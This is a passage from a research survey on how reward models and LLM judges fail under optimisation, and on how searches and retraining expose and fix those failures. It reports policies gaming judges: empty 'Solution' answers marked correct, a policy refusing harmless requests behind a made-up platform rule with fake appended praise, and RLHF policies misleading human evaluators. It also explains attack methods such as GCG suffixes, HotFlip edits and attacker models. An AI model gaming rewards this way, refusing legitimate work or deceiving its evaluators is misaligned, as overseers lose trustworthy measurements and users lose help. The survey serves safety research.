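Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search for false negatives as well as false positives. Their method, REFORM, uses the policy that writes a response as evidence of the response's quality. To find false negatives, they start with a policy that follows human preferences, so its answers should be good. The policy proposes its five most probable next tokens, and the reward model scores the unfinished response with each one added. REFORM keeps the token that gives a low score, after adjusting for the token's probability, and repeats the process for the next position.

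The search for false positives starts with a policy trained on preference data with the two labels swapped. This policy should give bad answers, and the search steers it towards high scores. Neither search changes the policy's weights while it runs. The limit of five tokens keeps the text fairly readable. Allowing ten or more uncovered more false positives but made the responses harder to read.

(The printed formula for the downward search contains another sign problem. It adds the log probability of a token to a quantity that the program minimises, which would favour improbable tokens. The upward search maximises, so adding is correct there. If the code has the same mistake, it would help explain the strange spelling in some of the examples below, but steering towards low scores could produce that too.)

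Pathmanathan and Huang tested this on reward models based on Mistral 7B, using two data sets about helpful and harmless answers. They compared it with asking a large language model to rewrite responses, either at random or to change a named attribute. Those methods also found false positives but mostly missed false negatives, which are good answers that the reward model scores low. Finding a particular reward model's false negatives seems to require using that model in the search.

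In one example, a user wants to cause an economic panic with a cyberattack. Both responses in the data set help the user, and they score 3.28 and 2.08. The search produced a refusal that scored −1.21. The refusal is clearly better, even with several misspellings and capital letters in random places. There is no score for the same refusal without these errors, so it is unclear whether they caused the low score.

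Another example is less convincing. A user asks what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank, and the data set's preferred answer is glitter. The search produced a long, garbled refusal that scored −3.56, compared with 0.73 for a suggestion of cat litter and crushed vitamins. Pathmanathan and Huang count the refusal as a false negative because it is harmless. But it is also a poor answer, because the user wanted a harmless prank and the refusal contains invented words.

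Responses sampled without steering provide better evidence. The researchers had sampled answers from a base model for a later training run, and then read some that their original reward model had scored very low. These included a factual answer to "What is crack cocaine?" (−19.6), a refusal to help someone manipulate public records (−11.8), and sensible advice to an environmental regulator about bribery (−11.2). Scores for different prompts aren't strictly comparable, but the ordinary answers the paper quotes from the data sets score between about 0.7 and 4.6.

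An inverted run could find these errors, because the base model already writes answers that the judge wrongly scores low. Picking the lowest-scoring of a few samples might be enough. A forward run would hide the errors, because it moves the policy away from low-scoring text. A model trained with this judge might stop giving factual answers about drugs, and its rising score would not reflect the loss. The examples are hand-picked and don't show how common such errors are, but they are a good reason to search the bottom of the scale as well as the top.

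The published example of a false positive concerns stealing personal data. Both responses in the data set help with the theft, and the reward model scores them 3.38 and 2.84. But it gives 6.03 to a badly misspelled version that mistakes a cryptocurrency exchange for a security program.

### Retraining on the errors

Errors found by the search can be added to the reward model's training data with the right label. For Adv-RM, Bukharin and colleagues paired each adversarial response with a better-than-average response from the starting model and labeled the adversarial one as worse. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch, attacked it again and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

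On real preference data, policies trained with the new reward models kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with an ordinary reward model. In the simulated task, the best quality reached during training rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that reward hacking started later. Accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark hardly changed (84.0% compared with 83.3%), which suggests that such benchmarks don't measure this kind of robustness. The whole procedure took 672 GPU hours, three times as many as ordinary training.

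Extra bad responses might help even if they weren't attacks. A method called RRM tests this by adding irrelevant responses taken from other prompts. It also made training more stable, but less so than Adv-RM. Adding more attacks didn't help further, and beyond about 1,000 pairs the resulting policies got worse, perhaps because the attacks resemble one another.

REFORM adds about 10% more pairs, all based on the 5% of original pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently. The retrained models were more robust on average when another language model made responses wordier, repeated harmful words or misspelled them, but slightly less robust to capital letters. Accuracy on unchanged pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one data set and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. With 512 test pairs, these drops are about three and nine pairs, well within chance. The reward model had to be retrained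 from scratch, because adjusting the existing one on the new pairs alone lowered accuracy to 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

Pathmanathan and Huang also report slightly less harmful policies. But their robustness test only checks whether the preferred response still scores higher than the other one, which can hide a new error. In one example, the cyberattack answer repeats its harmful words many times. The original reward model gave this version −8.4, while the retrained one apparently gave it 8.75, well above the 3.39 it gave the version without repetition. Retraining seems to have overcorrected in this case.

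Protection against one kind of attack also doesn't guarantee protection against another. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked reward models by editing rejected responses in up to 512 steps to make them outscore the preferred ones. They also inserted unrelated sentences into preferred responses and counted any rise in score as a success. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded before and after retraining. HotFlip uses the reward model's gradient to choose replacement tokens, as Greedy Coordinate Gradient does.

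| Attack | No retraining | Retrained on HotFlip edits | Retrained on several kinds of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors and shuffled words | 93% | 74% | 63% |
| HotFlip edits | 95% | 68% | 65% |
| Replacements that fit the context | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| Unrelated sentence inserted | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.03% |

Retraining on HotFlip edits also helped against typing errors, but hardly helped against inserted sentences. The success rates are high partly because the limit on edits was generous. Attacks using typing errors needed an average of 98 steps before retraining and 276 after the combined version of retraining.

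The third row may overstate the problem. After dozens of replacements that fit the context, a rejected response may have become a different and better one, and the test would not detect this because it measures only the score. Ranking errors are easier to define than harmful text, as Tamber and colleagues say, but the definition works only if the edits leave the response as bad as it was.

Policies trained with the combined reward models stayed closer to the reference model than policies trained in the usual way. Gemini 3 Flash preferred their answers 46.3% to 42.6% at one penalty strength and 46.1% to 39.9% at another, with the rest tied. The improvement is modest, and Gemini 3 Flash is itself a judge that could make mistakes.

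### What each search assumes about quality

| Search | Evidence about quality | When the evidence misleads | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | A second reward model's low score | The second model underrates a good response | Errors that both models make |
| Zhang and colleagues | Scrambling makes the text meaningless | Almost never | Errors in readable text |
| REFORM | The kind of policy that wrote the response | Steering turns a good answer into a bad one | Responses that the policy finds improbable |

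The least realistic text gives the most certain evidence of a mistake, because strings of code are obviously not a good story about a dog. REFORM's responses are much closer to what people might see, but a reader has to decide in each case whether the answer is still good.

Wrong evidence also does harm later, when it is used as a label in retraining. If Adv-RM's second reward model underrates a good response, training on that pair leads the target to make the same mistake. The human evaluators didn't confirm 21% of the attacks on Nemotron 340B, though this includes pairs they called equal. A person could check 1,000 pairs in a few days, which would cost little compared with the computing time.

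### Would normal training ever reach this text?

The scrambled nonsense matters little because a normally trained policy is unlikely to write it. A forward run's optimum is proportional to ρ·exp(*r*/β), so a high score has to make up for a low probability under the reference model. If that model chose at random among 128,000 tokens, any particular string of 2,048 tokens would have a log probability of about −24,000. The best nonsense beats GPT-5's answers by 26.3 points on average, which would make up for that low probability only if β were below 26.3/24,000, or about 0.001.

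But this nonsense is repetitive, and language models predict repetition well. If only 100 of the tokens were unpredictable and the rest added nothing to the log probability, the total would be about −1,180 and the limit for β would rise to 0.022. That is uncomfortably close to the 0.05 used in open-instruct, although the comparison is rough because the score scales differ. Some recipes have no penalty at all. Even then, the policy would have to sample the nonsense before it could learn to write it.

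*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when a KL penalty is enough, in theory, to stop a policy from exploiting a judge's errors. The answer depends on how quickly outputs become rarer as the judge overrates them more. Suppose a policy moves a small share ε of its outputs to text that the judge overrates by *s* points and that has probability *p* under the reference model. The average score rises by about ε*s*, and the KL divergence rises by roughly ε ln(1/*p*). If *p* shrinks like *e*^(−√*s*), an error of 10,000 points adds 10,000ε to the score and only 100ε to the divergence. The policy can then raise its score without limit while the divergence stays close to zero and quality does not improve. If *p* shrinks like *e*^(−*s*²), the same error adds 100,000,000ε to the divergence, and the penalty easily prevents it.

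Statisticians call the first kind of error heavy-tailed and the second light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, which supports the objection. They also warn that future sources of reward could have heavy tails, since heavy-tailed distributions are common elsewhere.

The objection is weaker for the other searches. Bukharin's evaluators found that even a long forward run produced a worse response in 18% to 24% of pairs, though most of its outputs were good answers with quirks such as too much formatting. The retraining results are stronger evidence against the objection. Correcting the errors that Adv-RM finds keeps training stable for two to three times as long, which suggests that policies do come near those errors. The attacks may also be extreme forms of milder faults that ordinary policies exploit,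 such as a reward for repeating the question.

Developers also use reward models to select training data and to moderate or rank responses. In those cases, someone outside the company may have written the text, perhaps to get a high score. A KL penalty doesn't protect against this, because it only constrains a policy during training.

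## How do language models used as judges fail when a model is trained against them?

Ordinary training can expose a judge's errors even when it isn't designed to look for them. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run on reasoning questions in which the policy learned to write only an opening such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." Its responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the judge, the general-purpose language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept marking them as correct.

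This judge had a much easier task than rating a joke. It was given the question, the response and a reference answer, and it answered YES if the response agreed with the reference answer and NO otherwise. The policy received a reward of 1 for a YES and 0 for a NO.

With such a reward, a policy can score higher by not attempting the questions than by answering them. On MATH, a set of high-school problems, the judge accepted the single word "Solution" 88.6% of the time, so a policy that solves 60% of the problems would get more reward by writing only that word every time. The KL penalty also discourages this less than it discouraged scrambled text, because many ordinary answers start with "Solution" and only stopping there is unusual.

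Suppose the reference model starts one answer in 100 with "Solution", and stops right after it in one of a million such cases. A policy that always does both has a log ratio of ln 100,000,000, or about 18.4. With a penalty coefficient β of 0.01, the penalty is 0.18 points, which leaves a reward of about 0.70, more than the 0.60 for honest work. With β at 0.05, the penalty is 0.92 points, and the trick earns less than honest work. The KL divergence rose sharply in the collapsed run, so if there was a penalty, it was too weak to keep the policy close to the reference model.

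### Empty answers marked as correct

Zhao and colleagues then gave many judges ten responses of this kind: a blank space, three punctuation marks and six openings in four languages. None contains an answer, so the gold measure is not in dispute and every YES is a false positive. The table shows how often each judge returned YES, averaged over the ten responses. The last column gives the highest rate for any single response on any data set.

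| Judge | General questions | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | MATH | AIME (olympiad level) | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 76.6% | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.2% | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 20.2% | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 2.6% | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% | 57.7% |
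| o1 | 0.9% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 37.3% |

Claude 4 Sonnet almost never accepted an empty response to a general question, but it accepted a blank space for 57.7% of the MATH problems. A low acceptance rate on one kind of question is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on another.

The usual checks did not reveal the failure. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, agreed almost perfectly with the researchers' own marks on 500 ordinary responses, with a Cohen's κ of 0.88 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But ordinary responses at least attempt an answer, so they don't test what the judge does when a response contains no answer to compare.

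Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the average rate from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt worked much better for mathematics, reducing Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. Perhaps the larger model had been checking whether the reference answer solves the question, which it does, and largely ignoring the response. But on NaturalReasoning the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so that can't be the whole explanation.

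For a more lasting repair, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled these sentences NO. They added them to 160,000 existing examples of judged responses and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on all of them. The resulting judge accepted 0.1% of the empty responses, and its agreement with people was 0.90. None of the ten test responses was in the training data.

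But most of that improvement came from ordinary judge training. An earlier judge, trained from the same model on only the 160,000 examples, had already lowered the average from 12.6% to 1.1%. The extra examples mattered more for the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. The ten responses are also a fixed list, and a policy can keep searching for others that work. Zhao and colleagues easily found new phrases by searching for text with a similar meaning, and GPT-4o accepted one of them, "mental process", for 16.1% of the GSM8K questions.

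### Judges that reason before they score

Most requests to a chatbot have no reference answer. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge that reasons before scoring responses to such requests is harder to exploit. The gold measure was the score, from 0 to 9, given by gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The study also used these scores to train smaller judges, versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The smaller judges then supplied the reward for training three policies with four to eight billion parameters, in GRPO runs of up to 1,200 steps.

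The non-reasoning judges learned to give a score immediately. The reasoning judges first learned, through distillation, to imitate the reasoning that gpt-oss-120b wrote before each score. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for scores close to the gold scores. For example, a score that was off by three points still earned a reward of 1 − 9/81, or 0.89.

Nearly every policy ended with almost the highest possible score from the judge that trained it, but the gold scores varied much more. The table also gives each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary responses, measured by Krippendorff's alpha and multiplied by 100.

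| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold scores of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rise, then fall |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with written criteria for each request | 89.7 | Rise, then fall |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning without distillation | 85.1 | Rise, then fall |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning with distillation | 85.9 | Very high |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning with distillation | 89.3 | Very high |

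A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary responses doesn't predict whether policies trained against the judge will hack the reward. The 14-billion-parameter judge with written criteria agreed more often than any other judge tested, and policies trained against it still hacked the reward. Larger non-reasoning judges only delayed the hacking, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

A likely explanation is that a small judge trained only on scores makes mistakes on unfamiliar kinds of response that gpt-oss-120b doesn't make. Distillation seems to have removed this difference. Longer reasoning also helped. Judges with 8 billion parameters that imitated short reasoning, about 43 tokens on average, led to worse hacking than those that imitated about 200 tokens, and those that imitated about 980 tokens led to the highest gold scores.

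### When the gold judge is wrong too

Liu and colleagues read the outputs behind the reasoning judges' apparent success. In one case, a user had asked for at least 350 words on habits that make a person successful. The Llama-based policy refused, citing a platform rule against writing essays. It then added text made to look as if the response had ended and someone else were commenting on it. This text praised the refusal and included a made-up rule that banned the request. The policy used the same approach in all 100 cases the researchers inspected.

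gpt-oss-120b gave high scores to refusals of harmless requests. The researchers had already warned it about such tricks in its instructions, and they rewrote the instructions several more times to target this one, without success. The gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, which suggests that the policies needed that long to learn the trick and that a shorter run might have missed it.

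The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which judges the creative writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2 by comparing a model's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4.1 preferred the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy's answers 89.6% of the time, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5 and 79.8% for o4-mini. The policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to o3. Its outputs included extra requirements that they met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as if the user had set them. The policies built on Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark.

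The gold measure itself failed here, because the experiment defined quality as gpt-oss-120b's score, and gpt-oss-120b rated these refusals as excellent. Someone who saw only the curves would have concluded that reasoning judges prevent reward hacking, and GPT-4.1's verdict would have seemed to confirm it. But GPT-4.1's verdict was weaker evidence than it seemed, because both models come from OpenAI and may share weaknesses, although the questions and the scoring format were different.

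Like the second reward model in Adv-RM, a gold measure can't reveal errors it shares with the judge, and here the judge had learned from the gold measure. A person found the problem by reading the outputs, which takes an afternoon for 100 of them.

### Higher scores for answers that are no better

Some exploits are much harder to notice by reading. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to write a preamble, a set of instructions placed before each question, for a second model that answered the questions. They left the second model unchanged. The judge, Cohere's Command R+, received only the question and the answer and scored the answer from 1 to 10, which served as the preamble writer's reward.

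For each question the small model wrote two preambles, *p* and *p′*, which led to answers with scores *R* and *R′*. Training lowered the loss

$$L = \left(R-R' - \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(p)}{\rho(p)} - \log\frac{\pi(p')}{\rho(p')}\right]\right)^2$$

where ρ is again the reference model. The loss is zero when the gap between the log ratios equals the gap in scores divided by β, which is also true of the ideal forward run's policy, ρ·exp(*R*/β). Alazraki and colleagues set β to 0.03, so a one-point lead should make a preamble *e*^33 times as likely, relative to the other, as it was at the start. The preambles were therefore free to move far from ordinary language.

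The table shows average scores for the answers of Command R7B, the model that gained most, on the benchmark MT-Bench.

| Who scored the answers | Without preambles | With preambles |
|---|---|---|
| Command R+ (used in training) | 7.29 | 7.93 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.58 | 8.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.40 | 6.71 |
| Claude Haiku | 9.02 | 9.44 |
| Human experts | 6.22 | 6.24 |

The gain transferred to three judges from other companies, but the human experts, who didn't know which answers were which, saw no improvement. Gains were smaller for stronger models (0.35 points for Command R and 0.16 for Llama 3.1 70B). On another benchmark, scored from 0 to 100, the preambles added 3.5 points with Command R+ as the judge and 1.2 with GPT-4.

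The preambles for the Command models are readable and mostly give a plan for laying out an answer. They led to mathematical solutions with separate paragraphs and clear headings, and the judges' scores rose most on mathematics and reasoning. But the share of correct final answers across all the models fell from 45.9% to 44.2%. Alazraki and colleagues suggest that layout alone may explain the higher scores. A direct test would be to add the same headings to the original answers and score them again.

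The answers are a better guide to what the judge rewards than the wording of the preambles, even readable ones, because a preamble can evidently change the answers in ways that its wording doesn't reveal. Many of the preambles for the Llama model just repeat phrases, and when the researchers gave the preamble writer no instruction, some of its output was a meaningless string of characters. These preambles worked about as well as the others.

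Neither people nor an automatic filter reliably detected the answers written with preambles. Sixteen annotators who knew about the possible attacks flagged 14% of these answers, compared with 12% of the untouched ones. They flagged 97% of the answers to which the researchers had appended a known score-raising phrase. A filter for improbable text missed 90% of the answers with preambles but only 4% of those with the phrase. The answers with preambles got past the filter because they are ordinary text, in a layout that judges rate highly.

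### A blind spot that judges share

As a defence against errors like these, a cheap judge can pass the cases it is unsure about to a better one, but this misses the errors it makes confidently. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement for safety training in *Jev-as-a-Reward*. Jev is a commercial judge that returns only a probability *p* that a response is harmful. Its confidence is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, and a response goes to a stronger judge if the confidence is below 0.93. A response with *p* = 0.3 would therefore get a second opinion, but one with *p* = 0.03 would not, even if it were harmful.

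Before any training, Lee and colleagues compared Jev's verdicts with human labels. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses but never confidently flagged a harmless one. Two open classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe, Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard, confidently passed 15 and 16 of those 30. If Llama-Guard-3's errors had been independent of Jev's, it would have confidently passed only about three of them.

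The researchers then used 1 − *p* as the reward in GRPO runs with two policies, built on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Two other models, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, measured the remaining harm without affecting the reward. In the main Llama run, the share of responses to harmful prompts that Qwen3Guard rated harmful fell from 10.3% to 3.0%. The share that Qwen3Guard rated harmful but Jev confidently passed fell from 1.48% to 0.54%. These confidently passed responses rose from 14.3% to 18.1% of the harmful responses, because training reduced the other harmful responses faster.

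The amount of harm in the blind spot had fallen by almost two thirds, but someone who tracked only the share would think that the policy was escaping into it. By Qwen3Guard's count, the amount fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, though only seven of the decreases were statistically significant.

Rounding the same probability to 0 or 1 reversed the result. The amount of harm that Jev confidently passed rose from 2.41% to 3.93% in one run and from 2.00% to 3.74% in the other. With the rounded reward, 92% of the groups for harmful prompts had eight equal rewards and so gave the policy no training signal, compared with 70% to 75% when the reward was the probability itself. Scores on a standard safety benchmark still improved in these runs, so the benchmark would not have revealed the problem.

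One reference judge wasn't always enough to detect the change. When WildGuard replaced Jev as the source of the reward, Qwen3Guard's labels showed no increase in confidently passed harm, but gpt-oss-120b's showed a rise from 0.95% to 2.01% in one of the two runs. Most of these responses began with a refusal and then gave the user what they asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe.

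Two people read 200 responses from the end of two Llama runs. Ten of the confidently passed responses were harmful according to the final human labels. GPT-4o-mini, the stronger judge in this set-up, caught none of the ten. The much newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one and no others.

Ten cases are too few for a firm estimate, since a judge that catches a quarter of such responses would still miss all ten about 6% of the time. The human labels are also unreliable. The two annotators agreed little better than chance (κ of 0.21), and none of the ten responses was labeled harmful by both. The judges may all miss the same kind of harmful response, or these may be borderline responses on which people disagree too. The automatic reference judges had exaggerated the problem, since people found harm in only 11% to 13% of the confident passes that Qwen3Guard flagged.

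Lee and colleagues cite a similar finding for other judges. In work by Rao and Callison-Burch, inexpensive language models repeated over 85% of the errors that judges like Jev made with the most confidence.

Lee and colleagues recommend an audit based on these results. Developers should first test the judge on human-labelled responses to see in which direction it errs. During training, they should track both the share and the amount of harm that the judge passes with confidence, using two reference judges that don't supply the reward. People should then read a sample of what the judge passed with confidence. Developers should repeat the first check with each new version of the judge; rescoring 4,324 responses with an updated Jev cost only 14 cents. The researchers worked out all the criteria, except the rule for choosing the confidence threshold, from the runs they report, so the audit still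 needs testing on other runs.

### People as judges

Human readers detected the fake refusals and resisted the well-formatted answers, but optimisation can mislead people too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed this with two policies. One, based on Llama 2 7B, chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. The other, based on DeepSeek-Coder 7B, wrote programs. The gold measure for the first was whether it chose the answer that several people had settled on without a time limit. For the second, it was whether the programs passed a full set of tests, averaging 34 per problem.

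Training used automated rewards in place of human judges. For the questions, the reward came from models trained on human judgments, either verdicts on similar arguments or general preferences about chatbot responses. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Human verdicts correlated more strongly with this reward (0.59) than with actual correctness (0.49).

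Afterwards, 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judged outputs from before and after training. They had three minutes per argument and ten per program, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
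| Questions, reward from general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the reward from similar arguments, the judges' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%. The judges used the full three minutes for the arguments both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they weren't being careless.

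The trained policy's arguments were more consistent, and its invented or selective evidence was more convincing. Its programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so people gave up reading them and ran tests instead. One program passed every test its judge had written but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, and its judge spotted the error easily.

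Wen and colleagues also trained policies on true correctness. These policies became more accurate and, when wrong, misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made errors more persuasive. A detector that had almost perfectly identified bad code from a deliberately sabotaged model did little better than chance on the misleading programs.

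Later results are mixed. The experts in Alazraki's experiment gave almost the same ratings with and without preambles, even though the judge was a model trained to predict human preferences. The experts had been told to assess correctness and quality, and headings may be easier to discount than invented statistics. Lee's two annotators couldn't agree on which of the responses that the automatic judges confidently passed were harmful, so human labels are a weak standard for checking the judges on those responses. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit or the skill of their judges, so it is unclear how many of the wrong answers the judges would still have accepted after an hour of checking.

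## What are deliberately bad outputs used for, and how do they change the model that learns to write them?

Developers can use deliberately bad outputs to expose a judge's errors or to retrain a reward model. They can also train a policy to avoid such outputs, or train one model to provoke them from another. The latter two uses usually require training a model to produce or provoke low-scoring text, which can change its behavior well beyond that task.

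### A second model that writes what the first should avoid

Ordinary reinforcement learning is poor at removing rare failures. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that it directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the policy samples that output. Otherwise the probability can fall only indirectly, because other outputs become more likely or because the policy generalises from similar outputs. If a failure occurs once in a million outputs, a run of 100,000 samples has about a 10% chance of containing it. If training leaves that rate unchanged, a chatbot that answers a billion requests would produce the failure about a thousand times.

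In a simplified policy with a separate adjustable weight for each output, ordinary training removes a below-average output more slowly as it becomes rarer. The output's weight changes at a rate proportional to its probability times its score minus the average score. For an output that scores three points below average, that product is −0.03 when the probability is 1% and −0.0003 when it is 0.01%.

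Zhao and colleagues' method, RePULSe, adds a second language model, the proposal model, which learns to write outputs that the reward model scores low. At each step, the proposal model writes several responses to a prompt and learns from their scores. The main model then writes its own responses to the same prompt. Its update makes its high-scoring responses more likely and the proposal model's bad ones less likely. The main model's loss is

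$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\sigma}[\log \pi(y)], \qquad \sigma(y) \propto \pi(y)\,e^{-r(y)/T}$$

The first term is the usual forward run. The second lowers the main model's probability for outputs from σ, a distribution that favours low scores, and each update treats σ as fixed. The coefficient α sets the balance between the two terms. Values of 0.1 to 0.2 usually worked best, and higher values lowered the average reward too much.

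The distribution σ has the same form as the optimum of an inverted run, but with the current policy π in place of the reference model, so it favours low-scoring outputs that the main model is still relatively likely to write. The best values of *T* were generally between about 0.03 and 0.2, though this depends on the scale of the scores. Even at *T* = 0.2, lowering an output's score by one point multiplies the ratio of its probability under σ to its probability under π by 148.

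In the simplified policy, the second term lowers an output's weight at a rate of roughly α times the output's probability under σ. If α is 0.1 and that probability is 10%, the rate is about 0.01, no matter how rarely the main model now produces the output.

Nobody can sample from σ exactly, so the proposal model only approximates it. RePULSe corrects for the difference by weighting the samples, so an output that is twice as likely under the proposal model as under σ gets half the weight. The proposal model also needs to cover many kinds of bad output. Reinforcement learning would let it produce only one kind, so Zhao and colleagues instead minimise the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which penalises the proposal model for missing parts of σ.

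The researchers first tried a more familiar update for the main model, which compared each bad sample's score with the average for the bad samples. This failed because half-bad outputs scored above that average, so the main model learned to write them. RePULSe instead lowers the probability of all the bad samples.

### Fewer bad outputs, according to the same judge

The first test used DistilGPT2, a small language model, with a toxicity classifier as the judge. The only prompt was "This man is a", and the model could add at most two tokens. This made it possible to calculate the exact probability that an output contained a word from a fixed list of mostly swear words. PPO and a simpler algorithm lowered this probability quickly at first but then made little progress. With RePULSe, it kept falling and ended much lower, while average reward was nearly the same.

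The final outputs were not good, though. Without a KL penalty, the main model wrote phrases such as "member member", which Zhao and colleagues attribute to a quirk of the toxicity classifier. RePULSe searches for outputs the judge rates worst, so it does not address outputs like these, which the judge rates too highly.

Two larger tests used chat models with 135 million and one billion parameters, and responses of up to 20 and 100 tokens. The training set had 20,000 prompts, some of them requests for harmful content. RePULSe needs two sets of samples per step, so with the same total number of samples, its main model received half as many updates as in the other methods. RePULSe still gave a better trade-off between average reward (including the KL penalty) and bad outputs, mainly where bad outputs were already rare. Results were similar when bad outputs were measured by the average score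 of the worst 0.01% or 0.3% of outputs.

A KL penalty makes some trade-off unavoidable. The optimal policy of a forward run gives some probability to every output the reference model can write, so pushing bad outputs below that level must reduce reward somewhat. RePULSe's advantage also depends on training almost to completion. With weaker penalties, where training takes longer, it fell far behind ordinary methods that had made twice as many updates.

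Here are three of the prompts used with the larger model, and what each model wrote near the end of training.

| Prompt | Proposal model | Main model |
|---|---|---|
| How to steal a friend's car | Gives steps | Refuses |
| The health benefits of drinking water | Drifts into a list of metals in urine | Gives ordinary health information |
| How to clear a drain with a plunger | Lists a caulk gun among the materials | Gives an ordinary guide |

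The reward model correctly scored these proposals low. But the two larger tests could miss a different kind of error, because in both of them the same reward model supplied the reward, guided the proposal model and defined a bad output. An output counted as bad if it scored below −5 in one test and below −7 in the other. The researchers chose these thresholds after reading samples.

If the judge had been the reward model that gave −19.6 to a factual answer about crack cocaine, RePULSe would have searched for such answers and made them less likely, and the evaluation would have counted this as an improvement. An ordinary forward run would also suppress them, but more slowly as they became rare. RePULSe removes this accidental protection by searching for them. The toy experiment avoids this circular evaluation because its word list is separate from the toxicity classifier.

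The researchers also attacked the trained models with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which searches for a suffix that, when added to a prompt, elicits a bad response. RePULSe seemed to make the attacks less successful, but the researchers tested only ten prompts and used the same reward model to define success.

Zhao and colleagues warn that the proposal model could do serious harm if someone stole a capable version, since it is explicitly trained to produce harmful output. They add that ordinary reinforcement learning on the negated reward does something similar, so their method doesn't create a fundamentally new risk.

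### Rewarding a model for provoking bad replies

RePULSe searches for bad outputs to a given prompt, whereas red teaming usually searches for prompts that draw bad outputs from a model. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a version in which an attacker model writes a question, a target model answers it, and a classifier estimates the probability that the answer is offensive. Reinforcement learning then rewards the attacker for questions that draw offensive answers, while the target's weights stay the same.

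The target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, and the attacker also started from Gopher. Before reinforcement learning, the attacker generated 500,000 questions, and the classifier marked 3.7% of the chatbot's replies as offensive. The reward was −log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive, so the attacker received 0.69 for a reply with *p* = 0.5 and 4.6 for one with *p* = 0.99. Any attacker output without a question mark received −3.

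With the weakest KL penalty, the attacker drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" With a stronger penalty, its questions were about as varied and effective as those written by people paid to provoke a chatbot.

The attacker can exploit the classifier's errors, as a policy can with any judge. Perez and colleagues suggest having people or other classifiers check the flagged replies, but this can't find failures the classifier misses.

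### Why attacks become repetitive

The "invisible" questions show how rewarding attacks individually leads to repetition. If one prompt earns 0.9 on average and another 0.6, the policy with the highest expected reward writes only the first. A KL penalty reduces this effect, but with β at 0.05 and equal starting probabilities, the first prompt would still be about 400 times as likely as the second. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) instead trains the attacker to write each prompt with probability proportional to its reward, which would give the two prompts 60% and 40%.

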